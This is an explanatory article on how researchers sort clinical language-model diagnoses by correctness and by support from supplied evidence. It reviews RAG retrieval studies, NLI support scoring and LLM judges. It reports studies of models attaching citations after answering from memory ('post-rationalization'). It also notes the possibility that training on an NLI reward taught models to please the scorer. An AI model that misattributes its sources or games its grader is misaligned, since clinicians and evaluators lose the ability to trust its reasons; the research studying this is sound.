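# Evidence-misled and hallucinated diagnoses: classifying what clinical language models do with the evidence they are given

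## What evidence are clinical language models given, and why is accuracy not enough?

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that learns to write by training on very large amounts of text) that doctors or patients use for medical work, such as suggesting a diagnosis. Hospitals and developers usually give the model *supplied evidence*, which is text to base its answer on, such as the patient's test results, a treatment guideline or passages from medical journals. Researchers who grade the resulting diagnoses can check whether each one is correct and, separately, whether the supplied evidence supports it. These two checks sort diagnoses into four categories: evidence-based correct (correct and supported), knowledge-based correct (correct but unsupported), evidence-misled (incorrect but supported) and hallucinated (incorrect and unsupported).

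### Parametric knowledge, the prompt and retrieval

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model, called parameters, which come to encode a good deal of medicine. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned this way and can recall without being given the information. The *prompt* is the text the model receives when it is used, including the question, any instructions, and the supplied evidence. Parametric knowledge doesn't include anything from after training, such as a drug approval last month, or, normally, anything about a particular patient. The prompt can supply both. But the model computes its answer from the prompt and its parametric knowledge together, and the answer doesn't show which parts came from which source.

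*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) supplies evidence to the model automatically. Developers cut a document collection into short passages and index them. When a question comes in, a search program ranks the passages by their similarity to it and puts the top few into the prompt. The model then writes an answer, often with citations. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that the method is meant to bring in newer information than the model holds and to give health professionals something to verify.

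Passages similar to a question often don't contain what is needed to answer it, though. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts evaluate each stage of the pipeline on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any fact that an adequate answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. For example, a question about whether poison ivy is contagious retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the two tested models cited were relevant.

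Plain RAG could also make a good model worse. GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest of the nine models in the study, scored 2.6 percentage points lower on medical question sets and 5.0 points lower on published clinical cases with plain RAG than it did without retrieval. Better queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of the loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain much of the information in the usual collections, so good passages add little while bad ones can still cause errors. They don't conclude that strong models can do without RAG. New guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records are not in any model's training data, and the benchmarks rarely test for them.

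### Three kinds of supplied evidence

*The patient's own record* holds symptoms, history, examination findings, laboratory values and imaging reports. It is the only kind of evidence about this particular patient, and the model has no other reliable source for the facts it states. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a program for checking medical AI responses, gives an example of a response that reported a patient's creatine kinase as 204.50 U/L. That number belonged to a different enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase; the creatine kinase value was 39.00. Unless the record contains a clerical error, such a mismatch is the model's mistake. Diagnoses are harder to judge because a record often contains the findings without the diagnosis. Inferring a disease from a raised enzyme takes medical knowledge, so a diagnosis usually goes beyond the record to some degree. The record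 doesn't have to name the disease to support a diagnosis, but its findings must warrant it.

*Retrieved passages* are about medicine in general, and a search program chooses them. If they are useless, the search may be entirely at fault. They can also reflect the model's first guess, since some systems let the model help write the query. In one pediatric case that Kim and colleagues describe, the model's initial reasoning favored parvovirus B19, so the search targeted parvovirus and never returned evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis (a tick-borne infection). Passages retrieved this way may be accurate and still favor the wrong disease.

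*Curated documents* are texts that a person picked, such as a guideline, a summary of a clinical trial or a hospital protocol. (The same guideline counts as a retrieved passage if a search program found it.) Experimenters like them because they know in advance what the documents state and whether they are sound. A sound document can still fail to fit the patient. In another example from the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, a response recommended a statin and cited guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The patient's LDL cholesterol was 195 mg/dL, and the recommendation excludes patients above 190. The citation therefore doesn't support the treatment, but the treatment may well be right, so a grader who looked only at the treatment could have passed the response without noticing that the guidance didn't apply.

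Many systems combine these kinds of evidence. The patient's record can support a diagnosis that no retrieved passage supports, or the reverse, so saying that "the evidence" supports an answer means little unless the reader knows which text the grader compared it with.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models are given the same patient record and both correctly diagnose heart failure. One cites the fluid on the chest X-ray and the swollen ankles noted in the record, while the other cites a heart attack two years ago that is not in the record. Both models receive the same score on a test of accuracy.

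Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, gave eight models the records of intensive-care patients with heart disease and asked for ranked diagnoses with reasons. Given only the record, Gemma-3-12B scored 46.5 and GPT-oss-20B scored 46.0 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of listed diagnoses that are correct with the share of true diagnoses that are listed. The difference is well within the margin of error. Yet the record supported the reasoning behind 56.3% of Gemma's correct diagnoses and only 40.2% of GPT-oss's. An automatic checker made those judgments using natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another, and the exact percentages depend on the checker. The same checker scored both models, so the 16-point gap is hard to dismiss, although the checker might give higher scores to one model's writing style.

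The gap matters because accuracy is measured on a batch of cases whose correct diagnoses are already known, while a doctor has a single case whose diagnosis she can't look up. She can check whether the model's reasons hold, but with GPT-oss-20B they would not hold for about six in ten of the *correct* diagnoses. She may therefore reject a correct diagnosis because its reasons are weak. If she instead gets used to accepting weak reasons, she loses her best chance of catching wrong diagnoses, which can also have weak reasons.

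US law has a version of this check. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion for exclusion, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when making a decision about an individual patient.

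A citation helps meet that standard only if the source exists and supports the claim. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about a third of the references that Llama-3.1-8B gave matched no retrieved passage; the model had produced them itself. For 77.2% of a hand-checked subset of these, the checkers could not verify that the source existed. The problem was much smaller for GPT-4o, where 11.1% of references matched no retrieved passage and 13.3% of the unmatched references checked were unverifiable.

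Some researchers have started to grade the evidence as well as the diagnosis. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has 15 models question a simulated patient as a doctor would, and scores each final diagnosis from 0 to 2. The three pieces of evidence that go with the diagnosis get a separate combined score from 0 to 2, and they earn a 2 only if all three are supported and consistent. A model can therefore do well on one scale and badly on the other.

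### Support and use

An answer, or the reasoning given for it, has *support* if the evidence backs it, which anyone with both texts can check. *Evidence use* is causal, meaning that the answer would change if the evidence changed. An answer can have support without evidence use, for example when a model recalls a diagnosis from training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree.

The distinction grew out of research on general question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages to contradict what a model had learned. One edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in the First World War, so a model that still answered "Germany" was answering from memory. Models trained on one set of questions gave the memorized answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions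 up to 75%. Larger models did so more often. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied citations. A model that has already learned that Berlin is Germany's capital can answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees, and its output looks exactly like that of a model that took the answer from the passage. They called this post-rationalization. To detect it, they copied a few words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for them, then ran the question again. Command R+, a model built for RAG, cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had earlier rated that passage relevant but left it uncited, and in 12% when the passage was chosen at random. These results describe older systems, since the 2021 models were small by present standards and Command R+ dates from 2024.

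Later models still have this problem, at least small ones. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on a model with 7 billion parameters, this time measuring how often it would have cited the passage with nothing planted there. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven followed the planted words. That is far below 57%, but the model and the scoring both differ, so the drop is not evidence of progress. They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two misplaced citations about as often as the original model and the third did so slightly more often, though the experiment could have missed a change of a few points. Rewarding correct answers therefore did not make the citations trustworthy. A citation that moves when someone plants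 four words is a poor guide to where the answer came from, but this does not show that the answer came from memory. Testing that would require changing the evidence for the answer itself.

### What "hallucination" means

Medical researchers use "hallucination" in several senses, and the main difference is what they compare the output with.

Some researchers define hallucination by comparing a model's output with the facts. *MHB*, a benchmark of complex clinical tasks by Lu, Liu and colleagues, defines it as plausible but factually incorrect information. A broader definition covers nearly any misleading medical content that could alter a clinical decision, and sorts it into five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Under this definition, a diagnosis can count as hallucinated because the model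 relied on an obsolete guideline, even if it reproduced the guideline faithfully.

Other studies compare the output with a source text. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, against the patient's record. It covers only faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the source, and not factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge. It grades each sentence from E1 to E4. E1 means the record supports the sentence explicitly. E2 means the support is indirect, as when a summary mentions diabetes and the record shows long-term metformin but no diagnosis code. E3 means there is no support, as with an appendectomy that appears nowhere in the record, and E4 means the record contradicts the sentence, as when the summary lists aspirin 325 mg and the record has 81 mg. E3 and E4 count as hallucinations.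 This method works well for summaries, which should add nothing to the record, but it fits diagnosis less well because a diagnosis is supposed to add something.

Some papers use "hallucination" more narrowly. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, plant a fabricated detail in the prompt and study the errors in which a model repeats or elaborates on it. Longpre and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, a model ignoring the passage and giving the memorized answer, so "Germany" counts as a hallucination even though it is true. Tamo and colleagues reserve the word for wrong diagnoses whose reasoning contradicts the evidence.

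The same answer can be a hallucination under one of these usages but not another. Suppose a model reads a false laboratory value in a patient's record and makes the wrong diagnosis that the value suggests. That diagnosis is a hallucination when judged against the facts, but not when judged against the record. The reverse is true of a correct diagnosis that nothing in the record supports. Even within a single usage, a hallucination rate can hide important differences between errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models in orthodontics, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out that such rates count a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

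From here on, a *hallucinated* diagnosis is one that is wrong and that the supplied evidence does not support. This definition is broader than the one in *EvidenceRL*, which requires the evidence to contradict the answer, and much narrower than the everyday use of the word for anything a model gets wrong. A wrong diagnosis that the evidence does support is *evidence-misled*. Hallucination rates from studies that use the word differently are not directly comparable with counts of this outcome.

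## What are the four outcomes, and what does each one say?

The two checks, for correctness and for support, form a table with the four outcomes as its cells:

| | Evidence supports the diagnosis | Evidence does not support the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis** | Evidence-based correct | Knowledge-based correct |
| **Wrong diagnosis** | Evidence-misled | Hallucinated |

The right-hand column covers evidence that does not support the diagnosis, whether it contradicts the diagnosis or has no bearing on it. The four names are descriptive labels rather than an established standard, and other researchers use different names for much the same outcomes.

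The grader has to decide which text counts as the evidence before checking whether it supports the model's answer. That decision can change the label even when the answer stays the same.

### One patient and two passages

In an invented case, a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much higher in the right arm than in the left, and a chest X-ray shows a widened shadow around the aorta, the body's main artery. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the artery's inner wall that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. A heart attack is a tempting misdiagnosis, and a dangerous one, because doctors treat some heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs, which can kill a patient with a dissection.

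The hospital's RAG system puts the man's record into the prompt and adds one retrieved passage. In one version of the case, the passage explains that tearing pain and unequal blood pressure in the arms suggest a dissection; in the other, it explains that sudden chest pain in a man of this age suggests a heart attack. Both passages are medically reasonable, but neither is about this man, so the grader has to read the passage alongside his symptoms to decide which diagnosis it favors.

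Two passages and two possible answers make four combinations. If the grader counts only the retrieved passage as evidence, each combination gets a different label. If she counts only the patient's record, two of the labels change.

| Passage favors | Model's diagnosis | Label judged against the passage | Label judged against the patient's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection | Dissection | Evidence-based correct | Evidence-based correct |
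| Dissection | Heart attack | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Heart attack | Heart attack | Evidence-misled | Hallucinated |
| Heart attack | Dissection | Knowledge-based correct | Evidence-based correct |

The record supports a dissection whichever passage the search returns. If a model reads the heart-attack passage and answers "heart attack," its answer matches the passage but conflicts with the record. Both labels for that answer are legitimate and useful, because the people who run the search program want to know that it returned a passage favoring the wrong disease, while the doctor wants to know that her patient's own findings don't fit the diagnosis.

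A grader could also count both texts, but then she needs a rule for when they disagree. Tamo and colleagues built one into the automatic checker behind the intensive-care results described earlier. It joins the patient's main complaint and history to each other section of the record in turn, and also to each retrieved passage when the system uses retrieval. It then scores the model's reasoning against each combination and keeps the strongest score, whether for or against. In the invented case, if the reasoning for a heart attack matched the passage strongly and clashed with the X-ray report only mildly, it would count as supported. If the clash were stronger than the match, it would count as contradicted. You can't tell from the final label which text decided it.

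### Names that imply a cause

Checking support doesn't show how the model reached its answer, but some of the names suggest that it does.

An answer can be classed as evidence-misled even if the evidence did not lead the model to the wrong diagnosis. Heart attacks are far more common than dissections, and a model might answer "heart attack" for any man of 60 with sudden chest pain, whatever passage it is given. Suppose an experimenter runs the case twice, once with each passage, and gets "heart attack" both times. Judged against the passage, the answer is evidence-misled in one run and hallucinated in the other, even though the passage made no difference to the diagnosis in either.

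"Knowledge-based correct" has a similar problem, since it suggests that the model recalled the right diagnosis from training. The model may instead have guessed, or used a part of the prompt that the grader didn't count as evidence. When the invented model answers "dissection" despite the heart-attack passage, it most likely used the blood pressures in the record rather than answering from memory. "Evidence-based correct" can also mislead, because of the post-rationalization described earlier.

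Knowledge-based correct diagnoses also vary considerably. *EviDial* (2026) tested three models on 87 predictions about depression. Prompted directly, each model got 52 right, and all three were right on the same 42. Only 8 of those 42 had sufficient evidence for the correct label. Another 28 had partial evidence or none, and the remaining 6 had sufficient evidence for the *opposite* label. All 34 without sufficient support would count as knowledge-based correct, but they raise different worries. In the 28, the models had too little evidence and should perhaps have reported that. In the 6, they gave the right label when the evidence favored the wrong one, which might reflect good judgment or might mean they ignored the evidence.

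A high count of knowledge-based correct answers can result mostly from how seldom the test supplied sufficient evidence, rather than from models ignoring the evidence they had. *EviDial* reports that about 83% of the correct labels in the test lacked sufficient evidence, as did 81% to 83% of the correct predictions, depending on the model. A model whose successes had nothing to do with the evidence would produce about the same share, but a careful model might too.

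### A finer division into six cells

Tamo and colleagues cross correctness with three levels of support instead of two: grounded (the evidence supports the model's reasoning), contradicted (the evidence contradicts it) and weak (the evidence does neither clearly). The six resulting cells map onto the four outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Reasoning is grounded | Reasoning is weak | Reasoning is contradicted |
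|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based correct | Evidence-based | | |
| Knowledge-based correct | | Weakly supported | Lucky guess |
| Evidence-misled | Grounded error | | |
| Hallucinated | | Unsupported error | Hallucination |

The six-cell version better separates missing evidence from contrary evidence, the distinction between the 28 and the 6 in *EviDial*. Readers can get the four counts by adding up the six, but can't do the reverse. The narrower meaning of "hallucination" mentioned earlier covers only one of the two cells in the bottom row.

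The match is close only if both schemes grade the same thing. Tamo and colleagues grade a model's *reasoning* for a diagnosis. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses the dissection but writes that the man's blood pressure is equal in both arms. The record contradicts that reasoning, so their scheme could class the answer as a lucky guess. A grader who compared only the diagnosis with the record would class it as evidence-based correct.

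Something like this happens in a real case from the paper. The patient had a 90% narrowing in one of the main arteries supplying his heart, and his listed diagnoses included chronic ischemic heart disease, meaning long-term damage from poor blood supply. Llama-3.2-3B, with no extra training, ranked coronary artery disease first, which is nearly another name for the same condition. It cited the 90% narrowing and the stent placed there, but it gave the narrowing of a second artery as 50% when the case summary has 80%. The checker scored this reasoning at 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, which counts as weak. So if the diagnosis counts as correct, its cell is "weakly supported" and its outcome is knowledge-based correct, although a cardiologist could see at once that the record supports coronary artery disease. The score may reflect the error about the second artery, the wording, or the checker's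 own limits, so it is poor evidence that the model relied on what it remembered.

The names in the six-cell table also imply different causes. "Grounded error" is the most neutral, meaning only that the answer is wrong and the evidence supports the reasoning. "Evidence-misled" implies that the evidence caused the error. An appendix to the same paper lists "reasoning failure" where the main text has grounded error and unsupported error, and that name implies that the model caused it. Either could be right in a particular case. The passage might be false, or accurate but about the wrong disease, or the model might have drawn a plausible but mistaken conclusion from a good record. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the retrieved evidence is reliable and doesn't check whether it is correct. Their labels therefore cannot distinguish these causes, and "evidence-misled" is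 best read as "wrong but supported."

The labels "lucky guess" and "knowledge-based correct" conflict more directly, because the same answer can receive both even though they imply different causes, luck and learning. Neither scheme includes a test to tell which cause applies.

### Labels for the step that failed

A different approach is to ask where the model went wrong. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) does this for general question answering rather than medicine. The passages needed for each answer are known in advance. The model answers and cites passages, and a set of rules compares the cited passages with the needed ones.

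To illustrate the labels with the invented patient, suppose the prompt contains ten passages. The right diagnosis requires two of them, one about unequal arm pressures and one about the widened shadow on the X-ray. The model answers "heart attack."

- If it cites neither of the two passages, the rules record a *localization* failure, because the model didn't find the evidence.
- If it cites one of them and misses the other, or buries them among irrelevant citations, that is a *selection* failure.
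- If it cites both and still answers "heart attack," that is an *integration* failure, because it had the right pieces and didn't put them together.
- A *conversion* failure is one where the cited evidence supports the right answer but the model writes down the wrong name, value or form, such as "aortic aneurysm" when the passages describe a dissection.

Two more labels cover success, which requires both the answer and the citations to be right, and output that a program can't read.

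These labels are more useful than the four outcomes for repairing a system. Localization failures might call for a shorter prompt or better search, while integration failures suggest a problem with the model that reads the passages. But the scheme has no separate label for misleading evidence. A model that cited a persuasive passage about heart attacks and one that cited a passage about indigestion would both have localization failures. The four outcomes separate these cases if the grader counts the cited passage as the evidence, because only the first model cited a passage that supports its answer.

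The step labels are also less certain than they look. Xia and a second annotator independently labeled 300 failed predictions and agreed on 213. After they settled their disagreements, the automatic rules matched the final human label in only 154 of the 300 cases. The largest discrepancy was in integration failures, where the rules gave 74 and the humans gave 16. The humans labeled many more failures as conversion failures than the rules did. An integration label therefore doesn't prove that the model had the evidence and failed to combine it. Xia uses the labels to describe broad patterns and bases the main conclusions on other measurements.

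Xia also asked every question without any passages, a measurement directly relevant to the word "knowledge." On questions built from Wikipedia that require combining several facts, the three main models scored between 0.24 and 0.30 out of 1 without passages, and between 0.67 and 0.73 with all the passages in the prompt. So the models could answer a fair number of questions from memory or by guessing. Running a medical case without its retrieved passage would similarly show whether the model could have reached the diagnosis unaided, though it wouldn't prove that the model did so when the passage was there.

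### How often does the model override sound evidence?

Here an *override* is an answer that goes against the supplied evidence. It is harmful when the evidence was sound, meaning it pointed to the right diagnosis, and useful when the evidence pointed to a wrong one. A hospital choosing a model would like to know how often it makes harmful overrides.

It may seem that the four totals should settle the matter, but they don't. Take 100 invented cases, graded against the retrieved passage:

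| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence-based correct | 60 |
| Evidence-misled | 12 |
| Hallucinated | 22 |
| Knowledge-based correct | 6 |

For simplicity, we assume that each passage supports at most one diagnosis. The passage was sound in the 60 evidence-based correct cases, where it supported the correct answer. It was not sound in the 12 evidence-misled cases, where it supported a wrong answer. It was also not sound in the 6 knowledge-based correct cases, where the model answered correctly but the passage did not support its answer.

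The remaining 22 cases are hallucinated, meaning the model's answer was wrong and the passage didn't support it. This label covers different situations. The passage might have pointed to dissection while the model answered "heart attack," which is a harmful override. It might have been about indigestion and pointed to neither. Or it might have pointed to a heart attack while the model answered "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lungs), so both were wrong in different ways.

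Let *h* be the number of hallucinated cases in which the passage was sound. The model then had sound evidence in 60 + *h* cases and went against it in *h* of them:

harmful override rate = *h* / (60 + *h*)

The rate is 0% if *h* is 0, about 15% (11 out of 71) if *h* is 11, and about 27% (22 out of 82) if *h* is 22. The four totals are the same in all three cases. At the lower extreme, the model never goes against a sound passage, and the hospital should work on its search program. At the upper extreme, the model goes against more than a quarter of the sound passages it receives, and better search might do little for those errors.

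The rate of useful override is just as uncertain. If all 6 knowledge-based correct cases had passages pointing to a wrong diagnosis, and none of the hallucinated cases did, the model resisted bad evidence in 6 of 18 cases, or 33%. If the passages in those 6 cases pointed to no diagnosis, it never resisted bad evidence. The uncertainty grows if a passage can support two diagnoses. A passage that lists both heart attack and dissection as causes of sudden chest pain might support the wrong and right answers equally, so even the 12 evidence-misled cases would no longer be clear.

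Published override rates also need care, because "override" has more than one meaning. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses it in the opposite sense. Its "parametric override rate" counts cases where a model answers correctly from memory but abandons that answer once it is given passages, so a high rate means that the evidence displaced what the model knew. Even with clean passages, the rate was 38% for GPT-4o and 42% for Llama-3.1.

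*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) is closer to the usage here. It applies the label "evidence overridden" when the search found relevant evidence but the model relied on its parametric knowledge instead. The study compares three runs: a strict one tied to the retrieved passages, a softer one that also allows the model's own knowledge, and one with no passages. The label applies when the strict run fails and at least one of the others succeeds. This comparison gives evidence about where an answer came from, which the four totals don't. But the label requires a correct answer from a run that can draw on the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't count harmful overrides. In those cases, the strict run would succeed and the softer one would fail.

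### The third fact

To calculate the harmful override rate, a grader has to record one more thing about each case, which is whether the evidence pointed to the right diagnosis. It is also worth noting whether it pointed to a wrong diagnosis or to none. Keeping the assumption that the evidence points to one diagnosis at most, the outcomes then divide like this:

| Evidence points to | Model is correct | Model is wrong |
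|---|---|---|
| The right diagnosis | Evidence-based correct | Hallucinated, by harmful override |
| A wrong diagnosis | Knowledge-based correct, by useful override | Evidence-misled if the model gives that diagnosis; hallucinated if it gives another |
| No diagnosis | Knowledge-based correct | Hallucinated |

At least one medical study has recorded something close to this. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions, giving them reports compiled from an online radiology reference. A radiologist judged whether the retrieved material was relevant, whether each answer was grounded in it, and whether the answer was correct. The material was relevant for 48 of the questions.

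Wind and colleagues' main table groups answers by whether the material was relevant and whether the answer was correct. On average, the models gave a wrong answer despite relevant material on about 9% of all 104 questions. Only 48 questions had relevant material, and the error rate among those was about 20%. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 got 3 of the 48 wrong, and Qwen 2.5-0.5B, a very small model, got 27 wrong. Wind and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but they don't apply the term to wrong answers given after irrelevant material.

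Relevance is still not quite what the override calculation needs, because the radiologist counted material as relevant only if none of it was incorrect or off topic. A report with a decisive clue and one stray paragraph would have failed the test. This affects the study's most striking result, that models answered correctly despite irrelevant material on 37% of the questions. For GPT-5, these were 47 of its 92 correct answers. Many of them probably came from what the model had learned, as Wind and colleagues suggest, and others may have been lucky guesses. But some may have come from a useful sentence in a report that was marked irrelevant because of another sentence.

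The grader would do better to ask which diagnosis, if any, the evidence favors. She should answer before she sees the model's output, since a confident diagnosis of heart attack could easily bias her reading of an ambiguous passage. Even then, labeling an answer a harmful override establishes only that it went against sound evidence. The model might have relied on its memory over the passage, misread the passage, or missed it in a long prompt, and telling these apart requires further runs with the evidence changed or removed.

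## How is a diagnosis assigned to an outcome?

Most studies cannot get enough of doctors' time to review thousands of diagnoses, so researchers often use software for both checks. In Tamo and colleagues' procedure, a language model labels each diagnosis correct or incorrect, a smaller NLI model scores how well the record supports the reasoning, and two cut-offs turn that score into a category.

### Checking the diagnosis against hospital codes

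The correct answers come from ICD-10 codes, which hospitals use to record diagnoses for billing and statistics. Tamo and colleagues keep only the codes that begin with "I," which cover diseases of the heart and circulation. They also delete the doctors' conclusions from the record, so the model has to infer the diagnosis from the findings.

For each patient, the model lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood and writes a paragraph of reasoning for each. A second language model, the judge, compares the name of each diagnosis with the patient's coded diagnoses. It is instructed to accept synonyms and abbreviations but to reject a different condition, severity or anatomical location.

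The judge is given only the diagnosis names, not the record, so mistakes in the codes carry over into the labels. Suppose an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but nobody coded it. A model that diagnoses it will be marked wrong, and if its reasoning also matches the ECG report, the correct diagnosis will be labeled evidence-misled.

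The number of answers also affects the outcome counts, which cover each patient's top three diagnoses. A patient with one coded heart condition will usually add one or two wrong answers however good the model is, unless several answers match the same code. In the published case of the man with the 90% narrowing, one version of the model got all five diagnoses right although the codes listed only four, so at least two of its answers matched the same code. Its top answer was "myocardial ischemia," a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The codes included an acute heart attack, in which muscle dies, and chronic ischemic heart disease. Cardiologists could reasonably disagree about whether "myocardial ischemia" names the same condition as either.

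*ROUNDS* (2026), which tests how models revise their diagnoses after advice, used GPT-5-mini to judge answers that simpler scoring couldn't resolve. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of these answers. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted. A judge that accepts invalid matches makes models look more accurate than they are, because it places some evidence-misled and hallucinated diagnoses in the two correct categories. However, these answers were harder to grade than the rest, and the physicians agreed with each other on only 84.6% of them.

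How often a model judge agrees with physicians also depends on the cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians' scores on 91% of emergency-room cases, slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. On another set of diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini agreed 68% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. It also describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

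Human graders are also imperfect. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models matched expert panels' scores more closely than a second group of human graders did, although that group scored only 30 cases. An automatic judge is therefore a reasonable way to grade correctness, provided someone has tested it on the same kind of case.

### Scoring support, one section at a time

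An NLI model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the hypothesis is the clinical model's reasoning, and each premise combines the patient's complaint and history with one other section of the record. The whole record would be too long for the NLI model, and most of it is irrelevant to any one diagnosis.

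Each comparison gives a score between −1 and 1:

support score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

For example, probabilities of 0.80 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.15 for neither give a score of +0.75. A score near zero can mean either that the section is unrelated to the reasoning or that the NLI model gives entailment and contradiction similarly high probabilities.

The program then keeps the score farthest from zero, along with its sign. The reasoning counts as grounded if this score is above +0.5, contradicted if it is below −0.5, and weak if it is in between.

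Suppose a record has three sections to compare. The middle column below gives invented scores for them, and the last column changes only the imaging score.

| | Original scores | Imaging score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical exam | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Imaging | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| ECG | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Score farthest from zero** | **+0.75** | **−0.80** |
| Average score | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| **Label** | **Grounded** | **Contradicted** |

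With the original scores, the reasoning counts as grounded even though the imaging report contradicts it strongly enough to cross the cut-off by itself. Lowering the imaging score by 0.20 changes the label from one extreme to the other, so a correct diagnosis would go from evidence-based correct to knowledge-based correct, and a wrong one from evidence-misled to hallucinated. The average barely changes and would count as weak in both columns.

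Tamo and colleagues also report the average score, but they base the labels on the largest one. This makes sense because a single finding can settle a diagnosis, and averaging would obscure it. If one section scored +0.95 and four irrelevant ones scored 0, the average would be only 0.19. But the rule does not account for which section matters most medically, so a stray remark in the physical exam can outweigh a scan that rules the diagnosis out.

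The rule also makes strong labels more likely when there is more text to compare. Suppose each comparison independently has a 10% chance of producing a strong score by mistake. With five sections, the chance of at least one such score is 41%. Adding three retrieved passages raises it to 57%. Real comparisons aren't independent, since they all include the same history, and a mistaken score has no effect if a genuine one is larger. Still, a drop in weak labels after adding retrieval could come partly from the extra comparisons.

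### Scoring the reasoning instead of the diagnosis

The score applies to the reasoning, which may be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. For the invented man with the aortic dissection, the model might write, "This 60-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain and high blood pressure, which suggest a heart attack." Everything before the last clause is in his record, so an NLI model could easily give the sentence a high score, and the label would then be evidence-misled. A doctor who read the whole record would see that it points to a dissection and would call the diagnosis hallucinated.

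The prompt makes this more likely because it instructs the model to use exact values from the physical exam and imaging as "anchors" for its argument. Even a poor argument will therefore tend to contain many accurately copied values.

Sound reasoning can also score badly. In the published case, another version of the model diagnosed a type of heart attack and cited the patient's raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The troponin value was in the record and a heart attack was among the coded diagnoses, but the reasoning scored −0.35. A version that used retrieval diagnosed coronary artery disease, cited the 90% narrowing, and scored −0.34. Both scores count as weak, so neither diagnosis could be classified as evidence-based correct.

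If the hypothesis were only the diagnosis, such as "The patient has an aortic dissection," an accurate NLI model would label many well-founded diagnoses "neither." The record no longer contains the doctors' conclusions, and findings that make a diagnosis likely don't strictly entail it. Scoring the reasoning avoids this problem but rewards accurate description as well as good inference.

Some of the difficulty comes from NLI itself. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) lists known limits of clinical NLI: the datasets contain accidental clues that can inflate a model's test results, performance falls on unfamiliar kinds of text, and entailment between two texts is not the same as factual support. Input length is also limited. *Natural Language Processing for Aligning Readings with Learning Objectives* (2026), a dental-education study that used the same NLI model as Tamo and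 colleagues, cut each pair of texts to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. A long history and a detailed scan report could exceed that on their own. If the software cuts off the end of the report, it may remove the finding that the reasoning depends on.

### Checking one program against another

Tamo and colleagues then trained five of the models, using the support score as part of the reward. The models could have learned to score well with the NLI model instead of using the record better, so the researchers rescored the answers with a second NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-large, which was not used in the training.

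Results also improved when measured with the second model. The share of evidence-based correct diagnoses rose by 1.0 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the model tested, and the share in the narrow hallucination cell (wrong diagnoses with contradicted reasoning) fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The changes were larger with the original NLI model, at 5.3 to 29.8 points and 1.5 to 13.4 points respectively. Tamo and colleagues think the gap arises because the second model had no biomedical training. That may be right, but some of the original improvement could also have been specific to the model that supplied the reward. The direction of the change looks solid, but its size is much less certain, especially for hallucinations.

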